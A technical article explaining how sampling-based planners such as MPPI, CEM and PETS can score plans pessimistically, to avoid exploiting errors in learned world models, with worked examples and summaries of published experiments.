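# Pessimistic and uncertainty-aware scoring in sampling-based control

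## Sampling-based planners and learned models

Sampling-based control chooses actions for a machine, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car, by trying them out in simulation first. A planner draws many candidate plans at random, each a sequence of future actions. A model predicts where each plan would lead, a cost function scores each prediction, and the planner acts on the plans with the lowest scores. In older systems, an engineer wrote the model as equations of motion. Many newer systems use a learned dynamics model, also called a world model, which is a neural network trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action.

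A learned model is wrong in places, so the cost it predicts for a plan can differ from the true cost of carrying it out. Pessimistic and uncertainty-aware scoring allow for this gap by adjusting each plan's score, so that a plan with an uncertain prediction needs a lower predicted cost than a plan with a reliable one to be chosen.

### Model predictive control

These planners usually run inside a loop called model predictive control, or MPC. At each time step the controller searches for the best sequence of actions over a finite horizon and applies only the first of them, as Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, define it. Then it measures the new state and plans again from there. Written out, the planner starts from a state $s_0$ and looks for the action sequence $A = (a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})$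 with the lowest total cost

$$J(s_0, A) = \phi(s_H) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),$$

where H is the horizon, c the cost of a single step (distance from the middle of the track, say), φ the cost of the state at the end, and f the dynamics model.

Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track this way for more than 100 kilometres. They simulated 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, forty times a second, which required about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model every second.

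Replanning corrects small mistakes. If a car slides ten centimetres further than the model predicted, the next plan starts from its actual position. Replanning helps much less once an action has consequences that are hard to reverse, like entering a bend too fast. Some set-ups also replan rarely. In experiments in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), an open-source platform for testing world models, the planner plans 25 simulator steps ahead and executes all 25 before replanning, so it can't correct for model errors during those steps.

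### The MPPI update

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the planner on Williams and colleagues' car, keeps one current plan and improves it by averaging. An update goes like this:

1. Start from the current plan $U$, which is mostly what remained of the plan from the previous time step.
2. Draw N sequences of Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_N$ and add each to $U$, which gives N candidate plans.
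3. Roll every candidate through the model and add up its predicted cost $C_i$.
4. Find the lowest cost, $C_{\min}$, and give each candidate the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-(C_i - C_{\min})/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(-(C_j - C_{\min})/\lambda\right)}.$$

5. Move the plan by the weighted average of the noise: $U \leftarrow U + \sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i$.
6. Send the first action to the motors, shift the rest forward by one step, fill the empty last slot with a default action, and begin again.

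Subtracting $C_{\min}$ doesn't change the weights, since the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator. It prevents the exponentials from all rounding to zero on a computer, as they would if every exponent were a large negative number. Williams and colleagues also penalize control effort, smooth the new plan with a filter, and generate a small share of candidates (under one percent) without using the old plan, so that the car can recover when a hard knock has made that plan useless.

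For example, three plans might have predicted costs of 1, 2 and 4, with a temperature λ of 1. Subtracting the minimum cost leaves 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials of the negatives of these values are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, which sum to 1.42, so the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (they add to 1.01 because of rounding). If the lowest-cost plan starts by steering 10 degrees left, the middle plan by going straight, and the highest-cost plan by steering 10 degrees right, the car steers by the weighted average, about 6.7 degrees left. At λ = 0.1, the lowest-cost plan gets nearly all the weight. At λ = 10, the weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, which is close to a plain average.

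### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) also samples and scores, but it makes a hard cut where MPPI uses soft weights. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over whole action sequences, with a mean and a standard deviation for every action in the sequence. One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw N candidate plans from the distribution.
2. Roll each through the model and compute its predicted cost.
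3. Keep the cheapest few, the elites, and throw the rest away.
4. Set the mean of the distribution to the mean of the elites, and its standard deviation to theirs.

After a fixed number of iterations, the planner returns the final mean or, in some versions, the best single plan it has drawn. If CEM keeps two elites out of the three plans above, the new mean is 5 degrees left with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the plan with a cost of 4 has no influence. The standard deviation shrinks as the elites become more similar, so the search narrows to whichever region has the lowest predicted cost. In Maes and colleagues' implementation, MPPI updates only the mean and keeps the standard deviation fixed.

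A common setting is 300 candidates, 30 elites and 30 iterations. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced a world model that researchers now use as a baseline, has this setting, as do the main experiments in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026). With these values, the planner scores 9,000 plans for each decision. If the horizon is five model steps, each covering five simulator steps, this takes 45,000 predictions.

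### Learning a model from recordings

To train a dynamics model, engineers record triples of state, action and next state while the machine runs under random commands, an expert's control or an earlier version of the controller. They fit a network $f_\theta$ to predict the next state from the current state and action. The loss is usually the mean squared error or, for a network that outputs a probability distribution, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded next state. Often the network predicts the change in state, so that $\hat{s}_{t+1} = s_t + f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$. When the recordings are video, an encoder network compresses each frame into a vector, the latent state, and the dynamics model works on those vectors. The cost of a plan is then typically the distance between the last predicted vector and the vector of a goal image.

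The training covers a single step, whereas the planner needs H of them. It gets them by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, and the errors go back in as well. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the one-step error of the model is at most δ at every state the rollout passes through, and suppose the real system stretches a gap between two states by at most a factor g per step. The error after t steps, $e_t$, then satisfies $e_t \le \delta + g\,e_{t-1}$, and so

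$$e_H \le \delta\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{H-1}).$$

Over 25 steps, the bound is about 5δ for g = 0.8, exactly 25δ for g = 1, and about 470δ for g = 1.2, so a network with the same one-step accuracy on two machines can be adequate for one and useless for the other.

Experiments support this, but they also show that errors don't always compound. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained one-step networks on a small linear system whose stability they could set. When the system was comfortably stable, the prediction error soon levelled off. The error climbed quickly as the system approached instability, and past that point it grew too fast for them to plot. They concluded that the system's own dynamics affect long-horizon error more than the details of the model or its training. Contact is harder still, because lowering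 a gripper by a millimetre can change whether it misses a block or sends it across the table, so no modest g holds there. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) accordingly targets errors that stay bounded and calibrated over the horizon the planner needs, rather than low one-step loss.

### Why validation error is a poor guide

The standard check on a trained model is its average error on recorded transitions held out from training. This average is a poor guide to how the model will perform in planning, partly because the recordings come from whatever controller was running at the time. The planner draws its candidates from Gaussian noise and then moves towards low predicted cost, which can lead it to unrecorded actions. Averaging also hides rare faults. A fault that affects one plan in a thousand barely changes the average, but a search through 9,000 plans would meet about nine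 affected plans even if it sampled without regard to predicted cost. If the fault makes the predicted cost too low, a search that favours low predicted cost is likely to settle on the affected plans.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how closely a model's likelihood on test data tracks the reward it earns when a CEM planner uses it. They trained 1,000 models of the cart-pole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the test data came from expert runs, but they found no clear trend when the data covered the whole state space. They also took one good cart-pole model and searched for small changes to its last layer, about one percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without hurting the likelihood. The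 reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. Because they searched deliberately for a bad model, this shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces one.

More recent world models have the same problem. On Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into place, Maes and colleagues compared prediction error with planning success on 256 trajectories in each of four conditions, from familiar expert data to random behaviour in altered scenes. Errors rose as the conditions became less familiar, but within each condition the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. An earlier survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, groups the proposed remedies into families. A model that was accurate everywhere would allow good planning, but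 an average error does not show where a model is wrong, and the planner's choice depends on where the errors are.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the system is random or because the model has seen too little data about it. The first kind is called aleatoric uncertainty. On Williams and colleagues' car, for example, a servomotor receives the planner's steering command and reaches the commanded angle with some random error. Data from a thousand more laps would give a precise estimate of the typical size of that error, but the model still couldn't predict the exact error on the next command.

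Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. A good cart-pole controller keeps the pole near upright most of the time, so its recordings contain almost no data about a sideways pole. Lambert, Amos and colleagues found that models trained on such recordings predicted badly over the rest of the state space. The motion of a sideways pole isn't random, so a few minutes of recording with the pole in that position would remove most of the uncertainty.

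Scoring should treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently. A planner may reasonably accept a known amount of servo noise, or require more clearance from the wall because of it. But if a plan passes through states absent from the model's training data, its predicted cost may be little more than a guess. The usual way to represent both kinds of uncertainty goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), which uses several separately trained networks. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement among the networks represents epistemic uncertainty.

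### Where caution can enter

In both MPPI and CEM, the planner sends the model N candidate plans and receives N numbers. The model affects the planner's next steps, whether weighting plans or choosing elites, only through those numbers. As *Bilinear World Models* (2026) notes, CEM treats the world model as a black box and does not use its derivatives. Similarly, a planner in the software of Maes and colleagues needs only a function called get_cost, which takes candidate plans and returns a cost for each.

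Other remedies reach further in. Limiting the sampled actions to the recorded range changes the sampler, stopping the search early changes the planner, and collecting more data means retraining the model. A cautious score needs none of this. It replaces the predicted cost $\hat{C}_i$ by, for example,

$$\tilde{C}_i = \hat{C}_i + \kappa\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is some estimate of how uncertain the prediction for plan i is and κ sets how much that uncertainty costs. Since a sampling-based planner takes no gradients, $u_i$ can be anything a computer can calculate, including quantities that involve sorting or taking a maximum.

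In the earlier example, the three plans cost 1, 2 and 4. If the first has an uncertainty of 2 and the others have none, then with κ = 1 the scores become 3, 2 and 4. The MPPI weights become about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the car steers 1.5 degrees left instead of 6.7. CEM with two elites is unaffected because the same two plans still have the lowest scores. The penalty would have to exceed 3 to remove the first plan from the elites. CEM uses only the order of the scores, while MPPI uses their differences divided by the temperature λ. The penalty's effective strength in MPPI is therefore κ/λ, so changing λ also changes the degree of caution. Adding the same penalty to every plan affects neither planner.

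One set of symbols covers the methods that build on this:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | number of separately trained models in an ensemble, its members |
| P | number of simulated particles that stand for one plan's possible outcomes |
| N | number of candidate plans per iteration |
| λ | MPPI temperature |
| κ | penalty weight on the uncertainty estimate |
| α | level of the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes |

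For instance, with P = 20 particles and α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost of the two worst particles. Notation varies between papers. Williams and colleagues call λ the inverse temperature, although raising it flattens the weights as raising a temperature would, and they use α for settings unrelated to risk. Tian and colleagues use λ for the weight of a penalty, which is κ here.

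## Why a planner selects its model's errors

Prediction errors matter when they make a plan's predicted cost too low, because the planner is then more likely to select that plan. The selected plans therefore have predicted costs that are too low on average, even if the model's errors average zero over all the candidates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

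### The optimizer's curse

Write the predicted cost of plan i as $\hat{C}_i = C_i + e_i$, where $C_i$ is the true cost and $e_i$ the model's error, and suppose that each error averages zero whatever the true costs are. Let i* be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and j the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

$$\hat{C}_{i^*} - C_{i^*} \;\le\; \hat{C}_j - C_{i^*} \;\le\; \hat{C}_j - C_j.$$

The first inequality holds because no plan has a lower predicted cost than i*, and the second because no plan has a lower true cost than j. The right-hand side is the error of plan j, which averages zero because j depends only on the true costs. The error of the selected plan therefore averages zero or less, and less than zero if errors sometimes change which plan is selected. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the same proof for values instead of costs.

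The notes also reproduce Smith and Winkler's examples. With three options of equal true value, the winning estimate is too good by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with ten options by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce this bias, because the winning option is then more often the one that is truly best. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the bias is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a fault in their simulation.

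A planner's candidates differ in true cost as well as in error. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and that true cost and error are independent and standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Predicted cost is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The lowest of 100 standard normal draws is about −2.51 on average, so the lowest predicted cost is near −3.5. True cost and error have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of that on average, and the selected plan has a true cost near −1.8. The best plan in the batch would have a true cost of about −2.5.

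In this example, the planner's estimate is badly wrong, but the planner still makes the best choice its information allows. Each plan's expected true cost is half its predicted cost, so both costs rank the plans in the same order.

### When some errors are larger than others

That changes once the model is more accurate for some plans than for others. If a plan's error has standard deviation σ and true costs are still standard normal, then

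$$E[C \mid \hat{C}] = \frac{\hat{C}}{1 + \sigma^2}.$$

Now let 90 of the 100 plans be familiar, meaning that they stay close to the recorded data and have σ = 0.2. The other 10 are unfamiliar, with σ = 3. The true costs follow the same distribution in both groups.

- The best-looking familiar plan has a predicted cost of about −2.5. Dividing by 1.04 gives a true cost of about −2.4.
- The best-looking unfamiliar plan has a predicted cost of about −4.9. Dividing by 10 gives a true cost of about −0.5.

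The planner selects the unfamiliar plan about nine times in ten. Averaged over all outcomes, the selected plan has a cost of about −0.7, compared with −2.4 for a planner that ignored the unfamiliar group.

Most of this damage comes from the error being larger for some plans than for others. The mean squared error over the 100 plans is 0.94, slightly less than the 1.0 of the earlier example, where the selected plan had a cost of −1.8. An engineer who checked only the average error would rate the second model slightly better. A large enough penalty on the unfamiliar plans would make the planner choose from the familiar group again, but the same penalty on all 100 plans would not change their ranking.

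Errors that all candidates share don't affect the choice, because they don't change the ranking. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value. The analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each option by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one option is overrated, and an overrated option is then chosen. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50 percent and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. Similarly, if a world model underestimates every plan's cost by 10, the planner still picks the right plan, even though every cost estimate is wrong.

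Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior expectation and ranks the options by the result, as the formula above does. This removes the bias if the distributions are correct. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those distributions, and for a neural network nobody knows σ in advance.

### More candidates and more iterations

The next table shows how the two examples change with the number of candidates. In the mixed case, one plan in ten is always unfamiliar. All figures are averages, and the last column gives the result of removing the unfamiliar plans before choosing.

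| Candidates | Equal errors: predicted cost | Equal errors: true cost | Mixed errors: predicted cost | Mixed errors: true cost | Familiar plans only: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 100 | −3.5 | −1.8 | −4.9 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| 9,000 | −5.4 | −2.7 | −10.2 | −1.0 | −3.7 |

With equal errors, searching more candidates makes the prediction more optimistic and the choice better. With mixed errors, going from 10 candidates to 100 makes the choice worse, because the planner chooses the single unfamiliar plan in a batch of ten only about a third of the time. At 9,000 candidates, it practically always chooses an unfamiliar plan. The true cost has improved a little by then, but it is still far from the −3.7 available from the familiar plans.

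Iterations add a second effect, since CEM samples its next candidates around the current elites. In the mixed case with 100 plans, about three of the ten best-scoring plans are unfamiliar, although only one candidate in ten is. If the next hundred plans had the same mix as those elites, more than eight of the next ten elites would be unfamiliar. This is only a sketch, because real CEM refits a Gaussian instead of copying the elites' mix, but it shows how a few iterations can move a search away from the data. Tian and colleagues found that longer CEM searches on released world models can end in plans that succeed only according to the model.

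The candidate count by itself has a fairly weak effect. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, show that if the N candidates are fixed in advance, and the errors are independent of the true costs and have light tails of scale σ, then the selected plan's expected true cost exceeds the best available by at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 9,000 raises the square root in the bound only from 3.0 to 4.3, while moving from a well-recorded region to an unrecorded one might multiply σ by ten. σ measures only the part of the error that varies between candidates. The proof doesn't cover CEM, which chooses later candidates based on earlier predictions, and Jia and colleagues treat the bound as something to test for CEM.

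Their tests found some failures caused by the search and others caused by the model's predictions. For tasks that CEM had failed, they scored a known solution with the planner's own cost function. On Push-T, with one of the released models, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 recorded candidates in 17 of 20 failures, so the search had missed a plan that the model would have ranked first. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the known solution never had the lowest predicted cost. The problem there was the predictions rather than the cost function, which separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to real outcomes but only 0.54 when applied to predicted ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A search four times larger lowered the cost of the real outcome only in the settings where CEM had been missing good plans, and the improvement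 was clear for only one of the models.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a harder search helps in MPPI, where a lower temperature λ means a harder search. Restated in terms of costs, lowering λ reduces the expected true cost of a plan drawn from the MPPI weights if and only if predicted and true cost are positively correlated under those weights. So the model needs to correctly rank the plans that currently look best. A good correlation over all candidates doesn't guarantee this, because a hard search gives nearly all the weight to a few of them.

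A stronger optimiser doesn't always exploit more of the model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares sampling planners with one that also refines its plans by solving a series of convex problems. Every planner's predicted return was too high by about 2, but the paper found no evidence that the refined search exploited the model more than sampling did. The value function, which estimates the return beyond the planning horizon, was fitted to give high estimates. If that raised every candidate plan's score by a similar amount, it would explain much of the overestimate without changing which plan was chosen.

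Better training alone is unlikely to rule out exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. The paper proves that on large, continuous sets of policies, unless a model ranks all policies equally, it either matches the true ranking exactly or reverses at least one pair. The proof shows only that a reversal exists, so it could be tiny or involve policies that no search would reach. The paper therefore also defines exploitability with a tolerance ε, and derives a planning horizon within which a model is provably not exploitable under this relaxed definition.

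### The World Models experiment

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration with neural networks in *World Models*. They trained a recurrent network on 10,000 games of random play to imitate a video game. In the game, monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by staying alive, up to a limit of 2,100 time steps. They then used an evolutionary method, CMA-ES, to search for a controller with about a thousand parameters that survived as long as possible inside the network's version of the game.

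In initial experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the simulated monsters from ever firing in some games. Its movements could also make fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller received the network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber think made such tricks easier to find. CMA-ES kept whichever controllers scored best on the learned model, so it favoured the model's errors as MPPI does, even though the controller didn't replan at every step.

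They countered this by making the simulated game more random. A temperature τ, unrelated to the λ of MPPI, controls how much the network's sampled next frames vary.

| τ | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player scores about 210 in the real game. At τ = 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so there was nothing to exploit or learn, even though the scores in the top row look like extreme exploitation. The rows from 1.00 upwards are better evidence, and they fit the idea that a trick which depends on one exact sequence of predictions stops working once the predictions vary. However, the scores at 1.00 and 1.15 vary from game to game by more than 500 steps in either direction. Extra randomness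 also affects familiar and unfamiliar situations alike, and too much of it makes the game too hard to learn from.

### Two models, one pool of plans

In most experiments, a better model also changes which plans the search visits, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from better choices. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) avoided this problem by having different models choose from the same plans. The test covered 1,911 states of the Push-T task, with 256 candidate plans for each, and the simulator supplied the true cost of every plan.

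One set of models learned from 164 human demonstrations alone. For the other set, half of the training windows came from branches. Pandya made each branch by starting the simulator from a recorded state and running the next eight recorded actions with random noise added. The branches gave the model examples of what happens after actions that the demonstrator didn't choose. Both sets had the same number of training updates, and the comparison used 15 training runs of each.

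| Average over 15 runs | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Error in block position under random actions (pixels) | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| Rank correlation of predicted and true cost | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Regret of the chosen plan | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| Optimism about the chosen plan | 5.93 | 2.27 |

Regret is the true cost of the chosen plan minus that of the best plan in the pool, and optimism is the chosen plan's true cost minus its predicted cost. Both are roughly in pixels. The two sets of models are indistinguishable on recorded actions, so the standard validation test would not have revealed a difference that cut regret by almost two thirds. The gain came from accuracy on actions outside the demonstrations, which is consistent with the two-group example.

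In control, for a planner that started each search from a learned policy, the branches raised the share of the target that the block covered from 43.8 to 78.4 percent. Following the policy alone reached 72.1 percent, so the planner did better than the policy only when it used the branches.

The branches didn't remove the optimism, since the improved planner predicted 10.9 pixels of progress per plan and achieved 1.2. Part of the drop in regret may also come from plans that bring the pusher closer to the block without moving it, because the cost function rewards approaching the block as well as moving it. When Pandya kept the learned proposals but scored them with the simulator, coverage rose by another 12.2 percentage points, so scoring errors were still reducing coverage substantially.

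### What replanning and new data correct

Replanning corrects the planner's starting state but not its model, so the same mistake can recur. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a gripper can slide through the corner of a block. The planner chooses this shortcut, and the gripper stops at the corner. The next camera image gives the planner the gripper's true position, but the model still predicts that the shortcut will work, so the planner may well choose it again.

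Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much feedback improves success on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks. With five-step rollouts, a planner that received only the first image and then worked from its own predictions succeeded in 23 percent of episodes. Observing the result after every step raised this to 30 percent. With thirty-step rollouts, the same change raised success from 36 to 52 percent. Model error explains only some of the remaining failures. Even with the real simulator as its model, the success rate of a planner that looked five steps ahead fell from 92 to 41 percent as the target's distance increased from five steps to twenty. This happened because distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress when the goal lies beyond the rollout, a problem that feedback can't fix either.

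New data changes the model itself. When a machine carries out an overrated plan, it records what happens in the situation that the model mispredicted. Retraining on that recording reduces the error there, and the plan loses its false advantage. In the two-group example, bringing the ten unfamiliar plans down to σ = 0.2 would improve the selected plan's true cost from −0.7 to about −2.5. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly running the controller in the real environment, saving what happens, and retraining the model and the controller. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) has a similar procedure for planners that follow the model's gradients. The procedure corrects the planner's trajectories with a simulator and fine-tunes the model on the result. Bakshi and Bose, whose planner had an exact simulator but a learned reward, found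 that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any other fix they tried.

This correction only fixes errors that make a plan look too good, because the planner tries those plans and the results expose the error. If the model overestimates a plan's cost, the planner doesn't try it, so the data never shows that the plan was good. The loop also needs a machine that can carry out bad plans without serious harm, which is reasonable for a simulated block but much less so for a car approaching a bend.

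A model trained once on fixed data has no such loop. Anyone who downloads a finished world model faces this situation, as does anyone with recordings from a machine that is too expensive or dangerous to experiment with. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, limits plain planning on a learned model to well-behaved systems whose data covers the states and actions well enough. Where coverage has gaps, the controller can still replan from each new observation, but the model doesn't change, so the controller can choose the same overrated plan every time the same situation comes up. The planner can still score such plans more cautiously if it can estimate σ for each one from the existing recordings.

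## Building an ensemble and rolling each plan through it

A planner can estimate how uncertain each plan is, without any new data, from the disagreement among several networks trained on the same recordings. Chua and colleagues used this idea to build a planner called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). It runs every candidate plan through an ensemble of B = 5 networks, averages the predicted returns, and uses CEM to search for the plan with the highest average.

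### How the members come to differ

Every member of the PETS ensemble is a probabilistic network, with a mean μ and a variance v for each component of the next state. For one component with recorded value s′, training minimises

$$\frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{v} + \log v,$$

summed over the recorded transitions. The first term makes errors expensive, but less so where the network outputs a large variance. The second term makes large variances expensive. In a situation that occurs often in the data, the sum is lowest when v equals the average squared error, so once the mean is right, v settles at the size of the system's own randomness.

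The members differ because each starts from its own random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample. For each sample, the software draws transitions from the recording at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the recording. Some transitions appear several times, and about 37 percent don't appear at all. If a situation occurs only once in the recording, it has about a 10 percent chance of being in all five samples, so usually some members have trained on it and others haven't. A situation that occurs a thousand times is well represented in every sample.

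Training pulls all the members towards the same predictions near the data. Further away, small differences in fit can grow. If two straight-line models fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 differ by −0.01 at 0 and by +0.01 at 1, they differ by 0.19 at 10. Neural networks extrapolate less regularly, but Chua and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fitted an ensemble to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, leaving out one full period in the middle. The members agreed near the points and tended to disagree far from them. However, they aren't guaranteed to disagree there, and all five can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

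Training on new data from a region where the ensemble members disagree should reduce their disagreement there, provided the networks are large enough to fit the data. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) uses this for exploration. Its CEM planner rewards disagreement, which a pessimistic score would penalize. In each round, a simulated robot arm carries out the plans on which the planner finds the most disagreement, and the ensemble is retrained on the results. The arm started lifting blocks after 30 rounds, or about 60,000 transitions, although it had no task.

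### Why one network's variance is not enough

An ensemble is useful even though a single probabilistic network already outputs a variance v, because the loss ties v to real errors only at recorded transitions. At other inputs, v can take any value, and Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or grow towards infinity. A collapse is especially bad for a cautious planner, because the planner then treats a guess as certain.

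Chua and colleagues therefore limited v to roughly the range it takes on the training data. This stops extreme values from ruining a rollout, but a variance inside the range can still be meaningless in an unfamiliar state. The disagreement between the five members' means is more informative, because it is small where training data is plentiful and usually larger elsewhere.

Even where v is accurate, it measures aleatoric uncertainty, so penalising it would discourage steering with a noisy servo no matter how accurately the model predicted the size of the noise.

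### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

A plan covers many steps, so the planner has to carry the uncertainty of each prediction into the next one. PETS does this by simulating P = 20 particles per plan, all starting in the current state. For each particle at each step, an ensemble member predicts the mean and variance of the next state, and PETS samples the next state from that distribution. Chua and colleagues compared two versions of this trajectory sampling, TS1 and TS∞, with three alternatives.

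| Method | How the state moves forward | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| TS1 | Each particle uses a newly drawn member at every step | The members' errors partly cancel over the rollout |
| TS∞ | Each particle keeps one member for the whole rollout | Each particle follows one complete guess about the system |
| Expectation | A single particle takes the ensemble's average prediction | All uncertainty disappears |
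| Moment matching | The software fits one Gaussian to the predictions for all particles and redraws every particle from it | Separate groups of outcomes merge |
| Distribution sampling | For each particle, the software fits a Gaussian to the members' predictions and draws from it | Groups due to disagreement merge, while groups due to randomness can survive |

The difference between TS1 and TS∞ can be large. Suppose half the members predict that a car drifts one centimetre to the left at every step, and the other half predict the same drift to the right. Under TS∞, the particles end up 25 centimetres to the left or right after 25 steps. Under TS1, each particle switches between the two drifts at random, and the typical distance is 5 centimetres, the square root of 25. The real car follows the same physics throughout, so if either half is right, it will end up 25 centimetres off, and TS1 will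 have understated the uncertainty by a factor of five.

Merging separate groups of outcomes into a single Gaussian causes a different error. If a gripper catches a block in half the particles and misses it in the other half, many of the particles redrawn from that Gaussian fall in between, in states that neither outcome would produce.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

TS∞ also shows how much of the spread is epistemic, because each particle can be traced to the member that moved it. Chua and colleagues measure the aleatoric part by computing the variance among each member's particles and averaging it over members. The epistemic part is the variance of the members' particle means.

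For example, with two members and two particles each, the first member's particles might end at positions 9 and 11, and the second member's at 19 and 21. The variance within each member is 1, so the aleatoric part is 1. The member averages are 10 and 20, and their variance, 25, is the epistemic part. The two parts add up to 26, the variance of all four positions. More data could remove nearly all of this spread. This calculation isn't possible with TS1, because each of its particles has passed through several members.

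The epistemic part comes out too high when each member has few particles. Twenty particles spread evenly over five members leave four for each. Even if the members agreed perfectly, their four-particle averages would still differ, with a variance of about a quarter of the aleatoric variance. On a noisy system, a planner that penalised the epistemic part would therefore partly penalise noise. The same calculation works for costs as well as positions, and the square root of the epistemic part for costs is a natural choice for the uncertainty estimate $u_i$ in a pessimistic score.

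### What the PETS experiments found

PETS starts with one trial of random actions. It trains the ensemble on the data from that trial, plans through the next trial with CEM, adds the new data to the training set, and trains again. On four simulated tasks, it took fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a model. On the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than Soft Actor-Critic, which also learns without a model.

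Chua and colleagues compared combinations of four kinds of model and different propagation methods to find out which parts mattered. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart-pole. Single probabilistic networks came next, followed closely by ensembles of deterministic networks, which output only a mean. Single deterministic networks did worst. The propagation method made only a small difference, although moment matching was unreliable on the half-cheetah.

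The comparison measured reward, not the gap between the predicted and true cost of the chosen plans, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble stopped the planner from exploiting the model. PETS also retrained after every trial, so any plan that exploited an error produced the data to correct it. And a better model changes which data the controller collects, so the rankings mix the effects of better scoring and better training data.

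How uncertainty was propagated had little effect, which suggests that most of the gain came from training. The expectation method came close to trajectory sampling even though it removes all uncertainty before scoring. Chua and colleagues similarly conclude that using uncertainty during learning mattered more than how the planner propagated it. Averaging also does not penalise disagreement itself, so later methods add a separate term for it.

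Particles did help with long horizons. On the half-cheetah, planning with deterministic predictions did badly when the horizon was too long, because errors compounded and the planner still relied on the predictions. With particles, the predicted outcomes spread out over time, so the average return depends less and less on later actions, and the planner effectively ignores the part of the future it can't predict.

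### The trap of a single random rollout

Rolling each plan through one randomly drawn ensemble member takes less computation than using twenty particles per plan, and the score is still correct on average. In MPPI, however, this biases the planner toward plans on which the members disagree.

MPPI gives a plan with cost S a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ). When it samples thousands of candidates, many land close to any given plan, and each gets its own random rollout. Together they pull the update towards that plan in proportion to the average of exp(−S/λ). The planner therefore behaves as if the plan had the effective cost

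$$\tilde{C} = -\lambda \log E\left[e^{-S/\lambda}\right] \approx E[S] - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{2\lambda}.$$

The approximation is exact if S is Gaussian, and otherwise holds when the spread of S is small compared with λ. It has the form of a pessimistic score with the variance as the uncertainty estimate, but the penalty weight is negative, −1/(2λ), so the planner gives uncertain plans a bonus. Lowering the temperature λ makes the bonus larger.

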